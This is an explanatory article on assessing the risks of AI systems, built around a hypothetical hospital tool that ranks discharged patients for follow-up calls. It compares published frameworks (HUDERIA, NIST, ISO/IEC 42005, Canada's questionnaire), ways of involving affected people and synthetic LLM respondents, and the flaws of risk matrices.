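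The Council of Europe has a list of "zero questions" about whether to build or use a system at all. Assessors consider whether existing processes would do the job better, whether the data are good enough, whether the organisation has the staff to manage the risks, and how much AI would add to existing risks.

The hospital can't answer that last question yet, because nobody has measured how well the doctors choose. To get a baseline, the team goes through last year's records and finds that nurses had phoned 450 of the 1,000 patients who later returned in an emergency.

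Before any testing, management also sets two limits. No group of patients should do worse than it does under the doctors' choices, and the chance of a whole ward going missing from the list for more than two days should be at most 5 per cent a year. NIST also includes setting risk tolerances in the map function, before measurement. If management waited for the results, it would be tempted to choose limits that the tool already met.

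### Who could gain or lose

The number of calls is fixed, so each patient the tool moves into the top 3,000 displaces another. Patients who gain a call are better off, but those a doctor would have picked and the tool leaves out may be worse off. Relatives have to cope when follow-up fails. Nurses might get a more useful list but lose some discretion. The hospital could avoid some emergency admissions, and the company earns its fee regardless of the outcome.

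The Council of Europe recommends particular attention to people who are disproportionately at risk, especially vulnerable to harm, or unable to influence how the system works. A patient who speaks little English and lives alone could be all three. The Council also has assessors reflect on how their own backgrounds limit what they notice. A team of English-speaking doctors and analysts might forget that some patients can't read their discharge instructions, and talking to those patients would help.

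### Finding the harms, including misuse

For each party, the team then works through the trustworthiness characteristics, looking for what could go wrong. In HUDERIA, assessors work out how a harm could come about before they rate it, which often gives them a hypothesis they can test. Suppose the tool relies heavily on past visits and diagnoses. People who struggle with English may see doctors less often and so have sparse records, which the tool may treat as a sign of good health. The team can check this by comparing results for patients who need an interpreter with results for other patients.

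A tool can also cause harm while working exactly as its developer intended. On a crowded night, a bed manager might take a low score to mean that a patient can go home early. But the company trained the tool only on people whom doctors had already judged fit to leave, so the score can't be relied on for anyone else. This mistake is foreseeable, and ISO/IEC puts "reasonably foreseeable misuse" under the same heading as failures in the 2025 standard.

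The Council of Europe also includes cumulative effects in the assessment. If local clinics and the ambulance service bought the same tool, a patient with a mistakenly low score could get less attention from all of them.

### How thorough should the assessment be?

A hospital can't study every piece of software this closely, and the methods differ most in how they select the systems to examine. Under ISO/IEC 42005, the organisation sets its own thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses. The Council of Europe's method has a triage stage so that low-risk systems can skip the later steps, but the assessor decides how to sort them. The Canadian and US bank methods are more definite about how to sort systems.

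Canadian departments answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points deducts 15 per cent from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, places the system at one of four impact levels. The level determines requirements such as the type of peer review and how much humans must be involved in decisions.

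Suppose the hospital tried the questionnaire and got 90 risk points, or 53 per cent, which is Level III ("high impact"). With 62 mitigation points it could deduct 15 per cent of that score, bringing it to 45 per cent and Level II, but with 61 it could deduct nothing. One point for a minor safeguard could change the level, although the risk to patients would be almost the same.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives a real example, a system that helps officials manage their workload of claims. The system received 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points on an earlier version of the questionnaire. This put it in Level I, which had no specific requirements for peer review or public notice.

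The questionnaire's main advantage is that two departments with the same answers get the same level, and the public can see how the level was set. But the weights given to questions are a matter of judgement. Questions about data carry up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for impacts such as effects on health, rights and income. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a US research group, also warned that scores from tools like this can create new risks if people make errors or misread the scores.

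The OCC suggests classifying systems by the potential consequences of failure, the transfer of agency (how far the system acts in place of people) and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. By the same reasoning, a three-line rule that automatically cancels follow-up calls would deserve more scrutiny than a large language model that drafts notes for a nurse to check.

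Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists further factors, including reversibility, effects on customers and the sensitivity of the data. It also explains that a human overseer "in the loop" approves an output before anyone acts on it, while one "on the loop" monitors the system and can step in.

A nurse decides whom to phone, so the hospital's tool has some human oversight, but nobody really reviews the decisions not to call. About 55 patients go home each day, and the nurses phone about eight and have little reason to look at the other 47. Because the consequences can be serious and oversight is weak where it matters most, the tool warrants a full assessment even if it is technically simple.

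The bank framework is guidance for examiners and sets no requirements for banks. The OCC considers it more applicable to generative and agentic systems than to older kinds of models, but its basis for classification seems sound for both.

### Measuring and testing

NIST recommends starting with the most significant risks, and here that is a missed patient. The team runs the tool on last year's records, giving it only the information that would have been available on each morning. It then checks how many of the patients who returned in an emergency would have been among the 3,000 whom nurses phoned:

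| | Emergency returns | Phoned on doctors' advice | Phoned if nurses followed the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who need an interpreter | 100 | 45 | 30 |
| All other patients | 900 | 405 | 520 |
| Total | 1,000 | 450 | 550 |

The tool finds 100 more of these patients than the doctors did, but 15 fewer of those who need an interpreter. The 30 in 100 comes from a small group, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 40 per cent, all of which is below the doctors' 45 per cent.

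The baseline has errors too. When a call prevented an emergency, the records show no emergency, so a doctor's good choice looks like a wasted call. If calls prevented 50 returns last year, the doctors had picked out 500 of 1,050 patients at risk, or 48 per cent instead of 45. Patients who went to a different hospital or died at home are also recorded as not returning. The team can ask neighbouring hospitals for their figures, and it should write down any errors it can't correct.

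The team can't tell from the records how nurses will react to the ranking, so it gives 12 nurses sample lists. Each list includes a low-ranked patient with a worried note from a doctor. Three of the nurses leave that patient out.

### Estimating severity and likelihood

Many organisations rate severity with a single word such as "moderate". The Council of Europe divides it into three factors, which the team can apply to a patient whom nobody phones:

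- **Scale** is how serious the harm is. It could be a few more days of pain, or a fatal infection.
- **Scope** covers how many people the harm affects, for how long, and what share of a particular group they make up. Nurses following the tool would fail to phone 70 of the 100 patients in the interpreter group who return in an emergency, compared with 42 per cent of the others.
- **Reversibility** is how far people can get back to where they were. Most infections clear up after late treatment, but an amputation is permanent. The Council points out that some people need more help than others to recover from the same harm.

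Keeping the factors separate prevents assessors from rating both a common, reversible harm and a rare, irreversible one as "moderate". The Council lets assessors decide how to combine the factors, which is itself a problem.

Likelihood is a separate estimate, and it has to refer to a specific harm. The tool will almost certainly miss somebody, but it is much less likely that somebody will suffer lasting harm as a result. To estimate the second likelihood, two doctors read the files of 50 patients who returned in an emergency after nobody had phoned them. They judge that a call would probably have prevented lasting harm in five cases, or 10 per cent, with a plausible range of about 3 to 22 per cent.

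Among patients who need an interpreter, 15 more missed cases a year would then mean one or two more people with lasting harm, and possibly three. Among other patients, 115 fewer missed cases would mean about 11 or 12 fewer people with lasting harm. These figures assume that a call helps both groups equally. It might help the interpreter group less if the nurse has trouble finding an interpreter, or more if those patients have nobody else to ask.

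### When data are scarce

Some harms have never happened at the hospital, so there are no past incidents to count. For example, a software fault could drop a whole ward from the morning list without anyone noticing for more than two days. For cases like this, NIST suggests using experience with similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from people outside the team, though none of these gives a probability directly.

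**Incident records** usually show how many failures people reported, but not how many hospitals could have had one. If the team finds four reports of similar faults and estimates that 50 hospitals have used such tools for two years each, the reported rate is four in 100 hospital-years, or 4 per cent a year. If hospitals report only one fault in five, the actual rate is 20 per cent a year. The team should record its assumptions about usage and under-reporting, because the result depends on them as much as on the four reports.

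**Expert judgement** works better when people answer separately before discussing their answers, because otherwise they tend to adopt the most senior person's guess. It also helps to ask for a frequency, such as how many of 100 similar hospitals would have this happen within a year. Suppose five people who know the hospital's systems answer 2, 5, 10, 10 and 40. The median is 10, but the team should find out why one person said 40. If she is the only one who knows that the hospital will replace its records software in March, her estimate may be the best one for that year.

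**Scenario analysis** breaks an event into steps and estimates the probability of each one, assuming the earlier steps have happened. For example, there might be a 50 per cent chance that a fault drops a ward during the year, a 40 per cent chance that the software then gives no warning, and a 50 per cent chance that staff then take more than two days to notice. Multiplying these gives a 10 per cent chance that all three happen. But the steps may not be independent. If most faults happen before long weekends, when temporary staff are on duty, the last probability might be 90 per cent, which would raise the result to 18 per cent.

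The three methods produce roughly similar results here, which is somewhat reassuring. This agreement would be less reassuring if the experts had taken their numbers from the same four incident reports.

### How to record uncertainty

For the missing ward, a range with its confidence level, evidence and time for revision would be more useful than "unlikely", because a reader can disagree with it and somebody can update it. The entry could read "4 to 20 per cent a year; low confidence; based on four outside reports, five staff estimates and one scenario; revise before the new records software arrives".

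The entry also needs to distinguish an unlikely harm from one that nobody has studied. Some published methods don't do this clearly. In the Canadian questionnaire, for example, staff who don't know an answer select the option with the lowest score. If the hospital had 90 risk points but didn't know the answers that accounted for six of them, it would score 84 and fall from Level III to Level II. The Government of Canada has departments complete the questionnaire again before a system goes live, when they should know more. But the highest score would still be a safer default, because it would give staff a reason to find the answers.

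HUDERIA has a subtler version of the problem, because the Council of Europe says the level of probability generally depends on the kind, quantity and quality of information indicating that a risk is likely to materialise. An assessor taking this literally could rate a harm as improbable just because few people had looked for it. It is better to record the probability and the strength of the evidence separately. For risks that nobody can measure yet, NIST asks organisations to consider ways of tracking them, so that they stay on the list of risks.

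### Choosing safeguards

The tool fails both limits that management set. It does worse than the doctors for patients who need an interpreter, and the chance of losing a ward from the list could be well over 5 per cent a year.

The Council of Europe ranks avoiding a harm first, followed by reducing it, restoring people to their earlier situation, and compensating them. NIST lists mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting a risk, in no order of preference. The difference matters most for transfer, because a hospital that buys insurance transfers its own financial risk without helping a patient whose infection goes untreated.

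The hospital can avoid the risk involving the bed managers by giving them no access to the scores. For the missing ward, it adds an automatic check that compares the number of patients on the list with the number who went home. If the numbers differ, the nurses go back to the doctors' advice for the day. Staff test the check by removing a ward from 60 trial lists, and it catches all 60. By the rule of thumb of 3 divided by the number of trials, it could still miss up to 5 per cent of faults. Replacing the scenario's 40 per cent with 5 per cent reduces the annual risk to between 1 and 2 per cent. Even if the new records software made a fault certain, the annual risk would stay below 5 per cent.

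The interpreter problem is harder because any solution takes calls from other patients. The team tries ranking these patients separately and reserving 400 of the 3,000 calls for them, about twice as many as they would get from the tool's single ranking. On last year's records, nurses would then phone 48 of the 100 patients in this group who returned in an emergency, and 495 of the 900 others who did. The total falls from 550 to 543, still 93 more than the doctors managed. A difference of three patients could easily be chance, so the hospital shouldn't advertise 48 as an improvement on 45, but it can reasonably say the group is probably no worse off than before.

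### The risk register

The team collects the results in a risk register. HUDERIA's version has four columns, for the area of concern, the risk, the result of the assessment and the approach to mitigation. This one also shows who can see each harm and how good the evidence is:

| Characteristic | Harm | Who suffers it | Who can see it | Evidence | Safeguard and residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
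| Validity | Nobody phones a patient who is getting worse | The patient and relatives | Only someone who compares call lists with emergency records | 20,000 past discharges; moderate confidence | 457 of 1,000 still get no call (550 before) |
| Fairness | Patients with thin records rank too low | Patients who need an interpreter | An analyst who compares groups | 100 emergency returns; moderate confidence | Reserved calls; 52 of 100 still get no call (55 before) |
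| Safety | A ward disappears from the list | Everyone who has just left that ward | Ward staff, if they look at the list | Outside reports, staff estimates, a scenario; low confidence | Automatic check; 1 to 2 per cent a year |
| Explainability | A nurse trusts a low rank over a doctor's worry | The patient | The doctor, if anyone tells her | 3 of 12 nurses in a trial; low confidence | Doctors can put a patient at the top; effect not measured |
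| Privacy | A relative answers the phone and learns the diagnosis | The patient | The patient, sometimes the nurse | Nurses' recollections | Identity check at the start of each call; not measured |
| Accountability | A bed manager uses scores to send people home early | Patients with low scores | The bed manager | None yet | No access to scores; monthly check of access logs; not measured |

The "who can see it" column helps the hospital decide which problems it can rely on complaints to reveal. If a patient's sister learns her diagnosis, the patient may well complain. In the first row, the emergency doctor who treats the patient doesn't know where the tool ranked her, and the nurse who didn't phone her never hears that she came back. Unless somebody compares the two sets of records, the hospital could miss hundreds of people a year without receiving a complaint.

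Under NIST's check on residual risk, organisations document the risks that remain for "downstream acquirers" of a system and for end users. The acquirer here is the hospital and the end users are nurses. Every harm in this register falls mainly on patients, so a team that followed the wording strictly could leave out most of the harm.

### Deciding whether to go ahead

The hospital can now go back to the zero questions, as the Council of Europe also suggests at this stage. NIST has organisations consider workable alternatives that don't use AI. Suppose the tool costs as much as a part-time nurse who could make 500 more calls a year. If one in ten of those calls went to someone who would otherwise return in an emergency, the nurse would reach about 50 more such patients. The tool reaches 93 more, so it still does better, but by much less than the company's brochure would suggest. Hiring the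 nurse would also avoid the new risks in the register.

With these figures, the hospital could reasonably either use the tool with the safeguards or hire the nurse. It should abandon the tool if the company refuses to allow separate rankings, because the tool would then break the limit for patients who need an interpreter. As a compromise, the hospital could start on two wards and extend the tool only if the results are as good as expected. ISO/IEC 42005 treats approval as a separate step from carrying out the assessment, and the person who approves the tool should preferably not be the one who promised savings from it.

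### Monitoring and reassessing

Monitoring is harder than repeating the original test because each month provides few cases. In an average month, about eight patients who need an interpreter return in an emergency. If nurses phone 48 per cent of such patients in the long run, then in about one month in six they will, by chance, have phoned two or fewer of the eight. The hospital should therefore judge the share of patients phoned over a year, and use quicker signals, such as the automatic check, to detect sudden faults. Morrison Foerster notes that the bank framework covers monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

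Calls that prevent emergencies also distort the data, because they make patients seem healthier than they were. If the company retrains the tool on those records, it may learn that such patients are low-risk and move them down the list. The team can reduce this problem by recording what the nurse found on each call, and by phoning five randomly chosen low-ranked patients a week to check whether the tool has missed patients at risk.

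The methods also differ in when a new assessment is due. Canadian departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, then review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Government of Canada suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people or have a high impact level. Under the bank framework, a material change is a reason to reassess. The Council of Europe lists the widest range of reasons, including changes in the law, in how staff record data and in how people behave. At this hospital, a new interpreting service that encourages more people to see a doctor would be one such reason. Their records would become fuller and their rankings more accurate, and the 400 reserved calls might no longer be the right number.

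## How can affected people take part, and does it change the result?

The hospital's team could have completed almost every step so far without speaking to a patient. It counted missed patients from the records, tested the ranking on nurses, and let management decide how much risk was acceptable. One argument for involving patients is that they know about harms the team would miss. Another is that people should have a say in what a hospital does to them, even if they have nothing new to tell it.

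*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) reviewed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, international bodies and campaign groups. Twenty-two of the organisations recommended participation as a way to anticipate risks, and 26 as a way to share power over decisions. These aims are compatible, but they require participation to be designed differently.

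### Finding harms and giving people a say

Suppose one in ten of the 2,000 patients who need an interpreter has had a follow-up call go wrong because a child had to translate. That is 200 people, or 1 per cent of all patients. If the team interviews 12 patients at random, the chance that at least one has had such a call is 11 per cent (1 − 0.99^12). If it interviews 12 patients who need an interpreter, the chance is 72 per cent, and if it interviews 20, the chance is 88 per cent.

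To find harms, the team should choose interviewees for what they are likely to know, and stop when it is no longer learning anything new. Interviewees need not all be patients, since an interpreter who has sat in on hundreds of calls may know more about what goes wrong than any one patient does.

But those 12 patients couldn't accept a risk on behalf of the other 1,988. Nobody elected them, and the hospital picked them because they might have had bad experiences. To have a real say, patients need some control over who speaks for them and some power over the outcome. A patient who only repeats what the team already knows adds nothing to the list of harms, but she has as much right to a say as anyone else.

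Timing matters more for the second aim. The hospital can learn about a harm at any stage, but patients can't help choose between the tool and an extra nurse once the hospital has signed the contract. *Which Humans?* (2025) recommends starting with the problem and exploring solutions together, without assuming that they will include AI. According to the paper, early participation should also help people anticipate harms.

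### Can the group stop the project?

The best-known scale of participation is more than 50 years old. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, drew on US programmes for poor neighbourhoods, including Model Cities, on which she had advised the federal housing department. Her ladder has eight rungs, in three groups:

- **Manipulation and therapy**, the lowest two, are not participation at all. Officials use meetings to win people's support or to correct their attitudes.
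- **Informing, consultation and placation** let people hear, be heard or hold a few seats, but officials still decide.
- **Partnership, delegated power and citizen control** let people negotiate as partners, hold most of the votes or run the programme.

In Philadelphia, residents reached the sixth rung, partnership. The city had written an application of more than 400 pages without consulting them. After threatening to protest, the residents rewrote the section on participation and won five of the 11 seats on the policy committee. Their organisation received more than $20,000 a month to pay for staff and organisers. The city's planning agency had to settle any differences with the organisation before sending a plan to the city council, so residents could delay plans they opposed, but the council kept the final veto.

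Only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared significant power with residents, and in all but one of those, angry residents had demanded it.

Arnstein admits that the ladder is a simplification. It also measures only power, and people with little power can still change a plan. In Denver, planners assumed that residents who bought from expensive local shops needed lessons in how to spend their money. The residents explained that these shops gave credit and were often the only place to cash a cheque. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up credit services. That was only consultation, the fourth rung, but it corrected a mistake that the planners probably wouldn't have found by themselves.

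Scales designed for AI ask much the same question. One, described in *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), has four levels: consult, include, collaborate and own.

### What each method can offer

| Method | Who takes part | When | Can they stop the project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and workshops | People the organisation invites, usually for their experience | Any stage, preferably before the design is fixed | No |
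| Citizen panel | Residents or patients, often drawn by lot | Before a major decision | Rarely; it usually makes recommendations |
| Standing council | Members who serve for a term, by appointment or election | Throughout | Only if its rules give it a veto |
| Survey of harm severity | A sample of the public or of the affected group | Before the organisation sets its limits | No |
| Worker representation | Union officials or elected staff | Before introduction and during use | Sometimes, where a law or agreement requires consent |
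| Complaint channel | Anyone who notices a harm and reports it | After deployment | Not directly, though complaints may lead a regulator or court to act |

Interviews and workshops are good at showing how a harm comes about, but not how common it is. A citizen panel has time to hear evidence and weigh a trade-off, such as how many calls to reserve for patients who need an interpreter. But a panel of 30 that mirrors the hospital's patients will include only three who need one. Members of a standing council, like the one that advised Amsterdam on a welfare model, can learn how the systems work and check what became of last year's advice.

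Worker representatives can have more power than any of these. In Germany, an employer generally needs the works council's agreement, or a ruling from a conciliation board, before it introduces technology that can monitor staff. But these representatives speak only for workers, so a nurses' union might well object to a hospital timing nurses' calls to patients, yet have no view on which patients get called.

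Surveys can reach many people, but an average can hide the ratings of the group most at risk. Suppose 90 patients rate a missed call at 2 out of 5 for severity, while ten who need an interpreter rate it at 5. The average is 2.3, which looks minor. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes a study in which ratings of the same AI responses differed by gender, race and political views. It says that a majority vote can erase minority views, so the hospital should report each group's ratings separately.

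People's answers also depend on what they think they can have. Surveys in Arnstein's day repeatedly found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds. Most of the women didn't know what else was possible, and Arnstein suspected they would have ranked playgrounds lower if free health insurance had been an option.

Complaint channels are cheap and deal with real events, but they miss people who don't know that a system has harmed them, like the patients nobody phoned. People who do complain may still achieve little. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) examined what people and organisations did after AI incidents. Affected users appeared mostly in public outcry and lawsuits, and affected non-users appeared even less often. AI companies were more than four times as likely to issue a statement or apology as to pay compensation, recall a product or change its design.

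Affected people can get help with this work. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) suggests working with ombudsmen and civil society groups that already act on their behalf. For example, an ombudsman with 40 complaints about missed follow-up might notice a pattern that no single patient could see.

### Do lay people find different harms?

The evidence suggests that involving affected people does change the result. *Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 295 US adults, recruited to balance age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant thought of a use for AI, described the harms it could cause if people misused it or it worked badly, and rated each harm on an eight-point scale.

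Ranking harms by severity can give a different order from ranking them by how often participants mentioned them. For AI that worked badly, 34 per cent of participants mentioned economic harm and 30 per cent mentioned physical harm, but they rated the physical harms as more severe on average (6.3, against 4.6 for economic harms). For misuse, the highest severity rating (7.5) went to harms that held back progress, such as slower science, but this rating is weak evidence because only about six people had mentioned these harms.

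Mun and colleagues then compared the answers with lists of harms that experts had compiled. Participants raised some harms that the experts had left out or covered in less detail, including distrust of institutions and stalled progress. They rarely mentioned two harms the experts had covered, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. The chatbot users whom Li and colleagues surveyed similarly overlooked data collection. Neither group's list could safely replace the other's, though some of the differences may arise because the experts hadn't answered the same questions as the participants.

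Most participants (83 per cent) also said their chosen use of AI should go ahead. The best predictor of a participant's answer was how much harm they expected from *not* developing the AI (a standardised coefficient of 0.27). The harms of misuse and bad performance had weaker effects that were not statistically significant (−0.08 and −0.12). If patients reason in the same way, a register that lists only the tool's harms leaves out what matters most to them, so the hospital should also ask what they would lose without the tool.

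A different list of harms may not lead to a different decision, and this survey didn't follow any real projects to see whether it does. Arnstein's cases involved real decisions, but she chose them to illustrate an argument. Together, the survey and the cases are good evidence that affected people contribute something new, but much weaker evidence of how often their contributions change the outcome.

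### Can a language model stand in for them?

Recruiting people is slow, and several companies now sell access to synthetic respondents, language models that answer as if they were a particular kind of person. Researchers have begun using them to pilot studies and replace people who are hard to recruit, according to *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026).

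Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues applied the idea to risk assessment in *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025). They used GPT-4o to list nine stakeholders for each of three AI systems, such as surgeons and patients for a diagnostic assistant. They then used a tool based on language models to identify which risks from an IBM catalogue applied to each stakeholder. They dropped one stakeholder from the fraud case because the tool found no risks for it.

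| System | Simulated stakeholders | Risks | Risks in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 8 | 30 | 20 (67%) |
| Autonomous vehicles | 9 | 25 | 14 (56%) |
| Medical diagnosis | 9 | 47 | 10 (21%) |

These figures may overstate disagreement. A risk counted as a conflict if even one stakeholder differed from the rest, so a split of seven to one counted as much as four to four. If eight stakeholders each had a 90 per cent chance of calling something a risk, and answered independently, they would be in conflict 57 per cent of the time.

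The researchers also reworded each stakeholder's description in six ways, and kept a risk only if it appeared under every wording that produced any risks. This removes risks that appear by chance, but it can also create conflicts. A risk with a 95 per cent chance of appearing under each wording would appear under all six only 74 per cent of the time, so two simulated stakeholders with identical views could easily seem to disagree.

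The study's main limitation is that it didn't question any real surgeons, passengers or bank customers. It shows that a model's output varies with the role named in the prompt, which is not evidence that people in those roles disagree. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic stakeholders may miss the complexity of real situations and suggest adding feedback from real stakeholders.

Models may also exaggerate the differences between groups. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the demographic details of real survey respondents and had them predict the respondents' answers. None did better than a table of the most common answer among people with the same details. On questions about values in 63 countries, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the best simple method. In the US data, politics explained about 1.5 per cent of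 the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent of the variation in the models' answers.

The larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest one. The four models didn't include the strongest now available, and a richer description of each person might work better than a few demographic facts. But anyone who wants to use a synthetic group should have to show that it works for their purpose. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) likewise argues that a model's general ability doesn't establish that its simulated answers are valid.

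The case for simulating people is stronger when the goal is to generate ideas. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites research in which models' preferences differed from people's but still helped to generate hypotheses. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) tests this use on a companion chatbot. Its program starts with a few roles, such as developer and end user, and has a language model suggest other people with a stake in the system. Simulated versions of these people then pass suggested risks to one another through a network, and the program prioritizes risks from those who connect otherwise separate groups. A simulated parent, for example, suggested that a child might rely on the chatbot instead of making friends.

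The program was a poor substitute for people. Workshops with 45 AI practitioners had identified 244 risks, and only 108 of them (44 per cent) matched anything from the program or the simpler AI methods tested alongside it. The researchers reported that the program produced more novel risks than those methods did, but they scored only the matched risks, so a practitioner had also thought of every risk they scored as novel.

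The program's risks did better as a starting point for people. Forty young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, worked in 11 teams to trace what a companion chatbot might lead to. The six teams that started with the program's risks found 21.1 risks on average, while the five that started with the practitioners' risks found 15.6. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences, so the difference came entirely from later, indirect ones. Eleven teams is a small sample, and a longer list isn't necessarily better. Every team was given risks to start from, so the experiment can't show what the users would have found without help.

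Zhou and colleagues insist that the program should prepare for participation, not replace it, and that nobody should give its output to a regulator as evidence from stakeholders. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) sets a similar limit on its tool, which shows designers how their assumptions about neurodivergent users affect a task but doesn't speak as a neurodivergent person. The paper cites earlier exercises in which people briefly simulated a disability, which could leave them with a lower opinion of disabled people's abilities.

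Even a perfect simulation would satisfy only the first of the two arguments, because a model might predict that a patient will object to a risk but can't accept the risk on her behalf.

### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that consultation is often for show. Kallina and colleagues also surveyed 130 AI practitioners, each of whom described one system. Twenty-eight per cent said their system affected the general public, but only 4 per cent had involved the public. Thirty-two per cent said it affected people who weren't users, and 11 per cent had involved them. Outsiders mostly tested prototypes or usability, after the main decisions had been made. One practitioner described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". The percentages are rough because the sample came mainly from an online research panel, but the gaps are wide.

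Before the first meeting, the hospital can write down which decisions are still open. Afterwards, it can publish what it changed and why it rejected the other suggestions. Both steps make it harder to run a sham consultation. If no decisions are open, the hospital should tell patients so and not call the meeting a consultation.

People also get tired of being asked for their views. Some of the residents Arnstein describes attended three to five meetings a week. "Nothing ever happens with those damned questions," said one woman, who noted that the interviewer at least got paid. Her complaint suggests paying people and showing them results. The hospital could also read its existing complaints first, so that it doesn't ask patients to repeat themselves.

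Spokespeople may not represent their group. A federal study of Model Cities found that the residents involved came mostly from the upwardly mobile working class, and that their agreement was unlikely to reflect the views of unemployed or young people. Elections, selection by lot, or asking several organisations instead of one would help. Elected politicians may not represent everyone either, though critics sometimes say they do. Arnstein quotes Adam Walinsky's example of Bedford-Stuyvesant, a poor area of New York with 450,000 people, which got its first member of Congress only in 1968, after a lawsuit. A small group of patients could just as easily go unheard on a hospital board.

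Cost is a fair objection to only some methods. If an interview costs $300, including the interpreter and a fee for the patient, 20 interviews cost $6,000. The tool costs as much as a part-time nurse's salary, and $6,000 is a small part of that. A citizen panel that meets for several weekends would cost much more, so a hospital could reasonably reserve it for decisions that affect many people or are hard to reverse.

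People who hold a veto may use it at others' expense. For example, patients who need an interpreter might block any plan that reserved fewer than 800 of the 3,000 calls for them, leaving fewer for other patients. Arnstein says such arguments against community control are "not to be taken lightly", but she also takes seriously residents' complaint that everything else has failed. The hospital could offer a narrower veto that lets a group block only plans that leave it worse off than it was under the doctors' choices.

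## How can conflicting scores and views be turned into one decision?

Consulting patients gives the hospital more information, but the hospital still has to choose a system. Measuring a trade-off doesn't show how to resolve it, and NIST leaves even the choice of metrics and exact thresholds to human judgement. Organisations use several rules to turn evidence into a decision, and two reasonable rules can lead them to choose different systems from the same evidence.

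### Likelihood and severity in a grid

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. An assessor places each harm in a cell, and the cell's colour, from green to red, sets the harm's priority. A matrix is quick to fill in and easy to read. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (2015), Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu report that the World Health Organization has adopted matrices and that the UK's National Health Service has detailed guidance on them.

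Many organisations number the categories and multiply the numbers. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects that such numbers show only an order, like places in a race. If a hospital rates a bruise 1 and a death 5 and then multiplies with those ratings, it treats a death as five times as bad as a bruise.

The boundaries between categories can also be vague. In car safety, one exposure rating covers situations that arise a few times a year and the next covers those that arise at least monthly, so a situation that arises six times a year could fit either. Krisper says that a borderline change can lower the safety level by one step and halve the development effort, which gives a manufacturer a reason to prefer the lower rating.

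Matrices can also put risks in the wrong order. Krisper repeats an example in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably get the top frequency rating, so the 10-pound leak ranks higher. But the one-ounce leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10 per cent. When severe harms are rarer than mild ones, the matrix's ranking can be worse than chance.

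Low, medium and high ratings can put hazards in the wrong order. Suppose a hazard's risk is its frequency times its severity, each measured from 0 to 1, and a frequency or severity above 0.5 counts as high. The hazard is rated low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. Suppose also that frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with severity 0.6 and frequency 0.15 is rated medium, but its risk is only 0.09. A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 is rated low, but its risk is 0.14. Every medium hazard on this line is less risky than every low one, so a manager deciding which to address first would do better to pick at random than to follow the ratings.

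Vatanpour and colleagues looked for this problem in Canadian data from 1987 to 1996 on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The more severe infections were rarer (a correlation of −0.81). Risks in the low category varied 1,000-fold, but none was greater than any risk in the medium category. Reversals appeared only when the researchers added hypothetical infections from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that the fault was real but had limited practical effect in this case. The data contained no high risks, so this was not a very hard test.

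The "correct" ranking in such tests is also debatable. The researchers calculated that TT virus was 30 times as great a risk as HIV because it was so much more common, even though they put it in the lowest severity category. A patient could dread HIV more without having made an arithmetical mistake.

Better design can only partly improve a risk matrix. Cox set three conditions for a sensible one: every red risk should be greater than every green one, a small change should not turn green straight into red, and equal risks should get the same colour as far as possible. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that only one colouring of a three-by-three grid meets all three. Every cell in the lowest likelihood or lowest severity band is green, the cell for the highest of both is red, and the rest are yellow. If each axis runs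 from 0 to 1 and is divided into equal thirds, the worst possible harm is green at any probability up to one in three, which few patients would accept.

Cox, as quoted by Wolters Kluwer, thought matrices could be very useful when severe harms are also the more frequent ones, but he warned that the opposite pattern may be common. Krisper would replace matrices with ranges. An assessor estimates how often a harm might happen and how much damage it might do, a computer simulates thousands of possible years, and the organisation checks how often the losses exceed its tolerance. This works better than a matrix for harms the hospital can quantify, such as the missing ward, but the hospital can't use a simulation to decide how many missed patients would justify a breach of privacy.

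### Adding up the scores

Suppose the hospital also wants software to pick out urgent cases among the referrals to its skin clinic, which nurses now sort by hand. Two companies offer systems. The hospital scores both systems and its current method from 0 to 10 on accuracy, fairness and explainability. It then multiplies each score by a weight for its importance and adds up the results:

| Weights (accuracy, fairness, explainability) | System A (9, 4, 3) | System B (7, 6, 7) | No AI (5, 8, 7) |
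|---|---|---|---|
| System A's developer (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 7.40 | 6.80 | 5.80 |
| Patients (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | 4.70 | 6.50 | 7.10 |
| Average of the two (0.45, 0.35, 0.2) | 6.05 | 6.65 | 6.45 |
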